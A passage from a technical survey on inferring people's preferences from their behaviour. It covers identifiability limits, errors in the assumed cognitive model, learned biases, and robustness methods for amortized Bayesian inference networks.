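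An early suggestion can also influence the decision it predicts. If an assistant highlights the snack it expects a user to want, she will look at it more, which slightly raises the chance that she chooses it. Her choice then seems to confirm the estimate, and an assistant that doesn't allow for its own influence will become too confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game also gives a practical reason for openness, because a person can teach an assistant what she wants only if she knows it is watching.

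## When an inverted model gives the wrong preferences

An assistant can infer the wrong preferences with high confidence. The user's behaviour may fit several sets of preferences equally well (a failure of identifiability), the cognitive model may misdescribe how the user chooses (misspecification), or the network may have learned the inversion badly. More simulated data can fix only the last of these problems. When behaviour is ambiguous, simulated people with different preferences also behave alike, so even a perfect network can only return all the candidates. Simulations from a wrong cognitive model all contain the same error, and the network learns that error more precisely as more are added.

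### Preferences that behaviour cannot single out

Suppose somebody takes an apple instead of an orange on 73 per cent of days. Under the softmax rule, her chance of taking the apple is 1/(1 + exp(−α d)), where α is her choice sensitivity and d is how much more she values the apple. So α d must be log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If α is 1, d is 1, but if α is 3, d is only 0.33. Ten years of such choices would determine α d precisely, but not α or d separately. A network trained on people with both sensitivities would have to rely on its prior to choose between them.

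For some purposes this doesn't matter, since she likes apples better either way. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that, for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, an observer who assumes the wrong sensitivity but is otherwise right will still rank all possible courses of action as the person would. But an assistant also needs to know how large the differences in utility are. In the fruit example of the previous section, asking the user which fruit she wanted was worth 0.18 to her. If α is 3 and her utilities are a third as large, asking is worth only 0.06, and the assistant should be slower to interrupt.

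Observing other choices can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If the canteen cut the price of oranges until she took each fruit equally often, the discount would measure her preference in money, whatever her sensitivity. Similarly, varying how clearly people see a target separates their costs from their beliefs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a related result for sequential behaviour, where observing a person in several environments narrows the range of possible rewards.

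### Explaining the same behaviour with opposite preferences

These experiments work only if the observer already knows roughly how preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens when he doesn't. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. They suppose that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that behaviour.

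Any reward function will do, because some planner always turns it into the observed behaviour. The smoker who wants to quit, for example, has at least these four explanations:

| Explanation | How he turns rewards into actions | What he finds rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | Being healthy |
| Rational | Always takes the most rewarding action | Whatever he actually does |
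| Perverse | Always takes the least rewarding action | Anything except what he actually does |
| Indifferent | Follows fixed habits, whatever the rewards | Nothing |

With suitable details filled in, all four planners predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can distinguish them. An assistant that picked the wrong one could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy the assistant follows will, for some reward function, lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

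Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so a program that generates the pair needs only a short addition to generate the behaviour, and no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The rational, perverse and indifferent explanations add only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. If that description takes a million bits, every explanation takes about a million or more, and these three come within a few hundred bits of the minimum.

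Favouring simpler explanations doesn't even distinguish a preference from its opposite. An observer can take any explanation, reverse the sign of the reward function, and have the planner reverse it back. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only two minus signs longer.

The proofs assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. The remaining step is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the three silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it by pointing to how detailed human biases are. A full account would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the result does not depend heavily on the conjecture. If it were false, the sensible explanation might be as simple as the others, and an observer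 would still have no reason to choose it.

### What reports and psychology can add

Inverse cognitive modelling avoids this result by fixing the planner in advance, apart from a few parameters such as noise or forgetfulness. Its defenders can argue that the choice of planner is not arbitrary, because psychologists have measured memory and attention in separate experiments and people can report what they want.

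Evidence about mental processes does help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. An eye tracker might help distinguish these explanations by showing whether she studied the cards or Bob's face, but the observer would still have to assume that looking at the cards means calculating the odds.

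Reports help in a similar way. If the smoker says he wants to quit, few people would still think that he values whatever he does. But a report is also behaviour, and the perverse planner could produce it by making him say the opposite of what he wants. The report counts as evidence only if the observer assumes that people mostly try to say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish it. They also point out that people must already share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

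This is enough to reject the perverse smoker, but finer distinctions are harder. According to studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the order of questions can change what people report about their values, and some participants changed their minds about which gamble was rational after hearing an argument. American and Indian participants also explained the same behaviour differently. To work out exactly how much of a person's smoking is due to temptation, a modeller would have to decide which of several conflicting reports to believe. Reports and experiments supply enough of the missing assumptions to infer broadly what somebody wants, but not enough to fix every parameter of a cognitive model.

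### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much it helps to know what people want in some situations. They trained a neural network as the planner so that it could learn a person's biases instead of having them built in. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations by walkers with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. Another version used no known rewards. It started with a planner trained to be optimal, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

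The simulated walkers moved through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of walker. One planned optimally, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, prone to temptation they foresaw, or prone to temptation they didn't foresee. Each type also had a version that added random noise to its choices. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards.

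| Method | Six walkers without noise | Six walkers with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network planner, assumes optimality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network planner, assumes optimality plus noise | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learns biases from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learns biases, starting from optimality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learns biases with no starting assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

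Predicting behaviour accurately, even in new situations, doesn't show that a model has inferred the right preferences. Without a starting assumption, Shah and colleagues' network inferred almost worthless rewards, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the walls of the maze were moved, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal walker's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started by assuming optimality. De Peuter and colleagues' unconstrained surrogate had the same problem with voting districts. It predicted people's choices better than a simpler model did but ranked the districts worse.

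Learning from known rewards, or assuming that the walker was competent, largely solved the problem. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because a network plans less accurately than an exact planner. For the optimal walker, the exact planner earned 98 per cent and the network with known rewards only 87, and they thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. It did for the walkers without noise, but over all twelve walkers, learning from known rewards did much better than the exact planner, which failed badly when a walker behaved more randomly than the planner assumed.

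The experiment partly supports the reply from reported preferences, since the known rewards on some tasks stand in for trustworthy reports from people. But the known rewards were exactly right, which ratings never are. Each walker also had the same bias in every maze, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### How errors in the model carry over to the preferences

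Any model of a person will contain errors. Researchers disagree about how much harm small errors do, but large ones can do a lot. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong bias reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases made rewards easier to infer if the observer knew about them. One simulated walker sees only a few steps ahead, so she settles for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. An observer who assumes she is a noisy but far-sighted planner concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

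Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic and one optimistic result about small errors in the assumed model of a person. The pessimistic result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In the proof, this person departs from the model only at the exact actions that were recorded. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because a real person who departed from the model at one pedal pressure would do much the same at nearby pressures.

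The optimistic result puts a limit on the average squared error in the inferred reward:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts from her true preferences, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the preference changes.

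The apple example shows how useful the limit is. Let the true d and the true sensitivity both be 1, and let d always lie between −1 and 1, so that c is 0.197. An observer who assumes a sensitivity of 1.1 infers a d of 0.91. The squared error is 0.008, and the limit is 0.010. An observer who assumes a sensitivity of 3 infers a d of 0.33, with a squared error of 0.44. The limit is then 2.8, which is too loose to guarantee much. Improving a model therefore brings a dependable gain mainly when the model is already nearly correct.

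The result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere. Hong and colleagues think that many natural biases meet this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that doesn't. The canteen customer who overlooks the oranges half the time doesn't meet it either. As her preference for oranges grows, her chance of taking an apple levels off at one half, but the condition would require it to keep falling. Cognitive models often include lapses of attention like hers.

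In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave walkers false beliefs about the maze or made them short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model shifted from near-optimal play towards the players' actual style, the estimate of where they were trying to land became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the test replaced the players with a single network trained to imitate all ten, and the improved models were mixtures that included this same network. Modellers studying real people can't improve a model by mixing in the exact process that produced the behaviour.

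### Small errors in how people discount the future

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that with any error in the discount rate, however small, an observer may infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of small errors about where each action leads.

Even a small error in the assumed discount rate can matter. Suppose a person values a reward one step away at 0.91 of its immediate value, but the observer assumes 0.90. He could add two imaginary terms to her reward function, a reward of 90 when she arrives at a certain bench and a penalty of 100 when she leaves it one step later. With his discount rate, the penalty is worth 90 on her arrival, so the two cancel, his model predicts the same behaviour with or without them, and no observation can rule them out. With her real discount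 rate, the penalty is worth 91, so each visit to the bench appears to leave her worse off by 1. If both terms were a thousand times larger, each visit would appear to leave her worse off by 1,000, and an assistant that planned with the inferred rewards and the correct discount rate would give up almost any other reward to keep her away from the bench.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small error in the discount rate causes only limited error in the inferred reward function. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the behaviour best, which excludes imaginary amounts that cancel. Skalse and Abate consider this assumption unrealistic. They also object to measuring errors by the squared distance between reward functions, since two functions with very small values can be close together and still lead to opposite actions.

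How much this threatens inverse cognitive modelling depends on the prior. The problem in the example comes from huge payments and charges that nearly cancel, and a network trained on people with moderate utilities would assign such rewards very low probability. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them. They leave open whether the same problem arises for people who discount hyperbolically, as many people seem to. The danger mainly concerns behaviour that unfolds over many steps, because a single choice between two snacks involves no discount rate.

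Their earlier paper also shows that an observer who uses the softmax rule will correctly identify the best course of action as long as the person takes the best available action more often than any other, even if the rule mispredicts how often the person takes each action. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee if the person makes any errors. The result applies to a careless person but not to the smoker, who smokes more often than he refrains.

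### Testing the network on simulated people

Researchers normally test an inference network on new simulated people, whose preferences they know. The cognitive model generates both the training and test data, so success shows only that the network has learned to invert that model.

Even for this purpose, the network should measure its uncertainty correctly as well as give accurate estimates. Simulation-based calibration tests its uncertainty. The modeller draws a preference from the prior, simulates the behaviour, and has the network draw, say, nine values from its posterior. She counts how many of the nine lie below the true preference and repeats this for many simulated people. If the posterior is correct, the true preference is distributed like a tenth draw, so each count from 0 to 9 should occur 10 per cent of the time. If the network is overconfident, its nine values lie too close together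 and the true preference often falls outside them, which makes 0 and 9 too common. If its estimates are too high, low counts are too common. A network that returned the prior whatever the behaviour would pass this test, so the modeller must also check the accuracy of the estimates.

*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* reports a network that passed both tests. From 200 simulated decisions per person, it estimated how fast evidence accumulates with a typical error of 0.113, compared with 0.115 for Markov chain Monte Carlo. But the simulated data included no careless responses. In the drift diffusion model, part of every response time is a fixed delay for seeing the options and pressing the key, and this delay must be shorter than the person's fastest response. If someone hits a key by accident after a tenth of a second, the estimated delay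 has to fall below that, and the other estimates shift to compensate.

Such accidents mislead classical methods too, but a network can also fail in another way. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes a newer version of the inference software mentioned in the first section. It explains that Markov chain Monte Carlo, if it runs properly, returns the posterior that follows from the assumed model, even when the model is wrong, whereas a network learns to approximate that posterior only for behaviour like its training data. For other behaviour, the network's answer may not follow from Bayes' rule under any model. Misspecification can therefore cause network error as well, and more simulations from the same model may not fix it, because the model rarely produces such behaviour.

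### Checks on real behaviour

In a posterior predictive check, the modeller simulates behaviour from the cognitive model using the inferred preferences and limits, and compares it with what the person did. If the simulated responses are never as slow as the real ones, for example, something is wrong with the network or the cognitive model. To find out which, she can run Markov chain Monte Carlo with the same cognitive model on a few of the people, if she can compute the likelihood or has a good surrogate for it. If the resulting posterior differs from the network's, the network is wrong, but if the two agree and the simulations still don't match the behaviour, the problem is in the cognitive model.

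Passing the check does not show that the preferences are right. Both explanations of the person who takes an apple on 73 per cent of days would pass, and so would all four explanations of the smoker.

The modeller can also look for people whose behaviour is unlike the training data. If the summary network's output for a real person is far from its outputs for simulated people, the network hasn't learned to interpret that person's behaviour, and the modeller should distrust the estimate or use a slower method. This works only if the unusual behaviour also makes the summary unusual. For example, a look at a snack after the person has chosen it is recorded like any other fixation, so a record full of such looks could still produce an ordinary summary.

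### Making networks more robust

The simplest remedy is to include careless responses in the simulated training data. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, who tested the drift diffusion network, replaced some of the simulated observations with contaminants from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often. They judged the result by two standard measures. The first is how far the estimate moves as a single observation becomes more extreme; an ordinary average moves without limit. The second is the breakdown point, the share of bad observations needed to make the estimate useless. A single bad observation can ruin an average, while a median remains usable until about half the observations are bad. Training with the contaminants limited the effect of one extreme observation and substantially raised the breakdown point, but it lost some accuracy and precision on clean data.

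Another remedy uses real behaviour in training without needing to know anybody's preferences. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) exploits the fact that, by Bayes' rule,

prior × likelihood / posterior

is the marginal likelihood, which is the same for every possible preference. In the table for the person who took one apple, this ratio is 0.50 in all three rows. Suppose a network gave the three values of d posterior probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The ratios would be 0.90, 0.56 and 0.41, and their disagreement would expose the error even though nobody knows what the person likes. Training adds a penalty for such disagreement on real records.

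In a simple test, networks estimated an unknown mean whose simulated values averaged 0. When the observed value was 2 or more, the ordinary network gave far too narrow a posterior, with almost no width. The network with the added penalty remained accurate beyond 3, which was outside the range of its training data. The method needs a likelihood or a surrogate for it, which may be hard to obtain for models of gaze. It also brings the network closer to the posterior of the assumed cognitive model, so if that model is wrong, the network will reproduce its wrong answer more closely.

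Unsupervised domain adaptation trains the network so that its summaries of real behaviour resemble its summaries of simulated behaviour. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) tests this method separately on errors in the simulated population, such as a wrong average or spread, and on errors in how the data arise, such as extra noise or contaminants. If a clinic's patients press keys carelessly, making their summaries look more like the simulated ones could remove the effect of that carelessness. But if they are really less willing to wait than the simulated people, it could remove the difference the clinic wants to measure.

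O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, model the gap between simulation and reality more explicitly. Their network learns this error model together with the posterior, from real observations whose hidden quantities are unknown. On test problems with deliberately wrong simulators, it outperformed earlier methods on several measures. Researchers can also inspect the error model to see where the simulator fails. The method needs many observations, so it suits a study of many people better than an assistant with its first user.

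Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to a learned error model. If people smoke more often than the cognitive model predicts, the network could attribute the excess to an error in the cognitive model or to a stronger liking for cigarettes. We can't tell which is right from their smoking alone.
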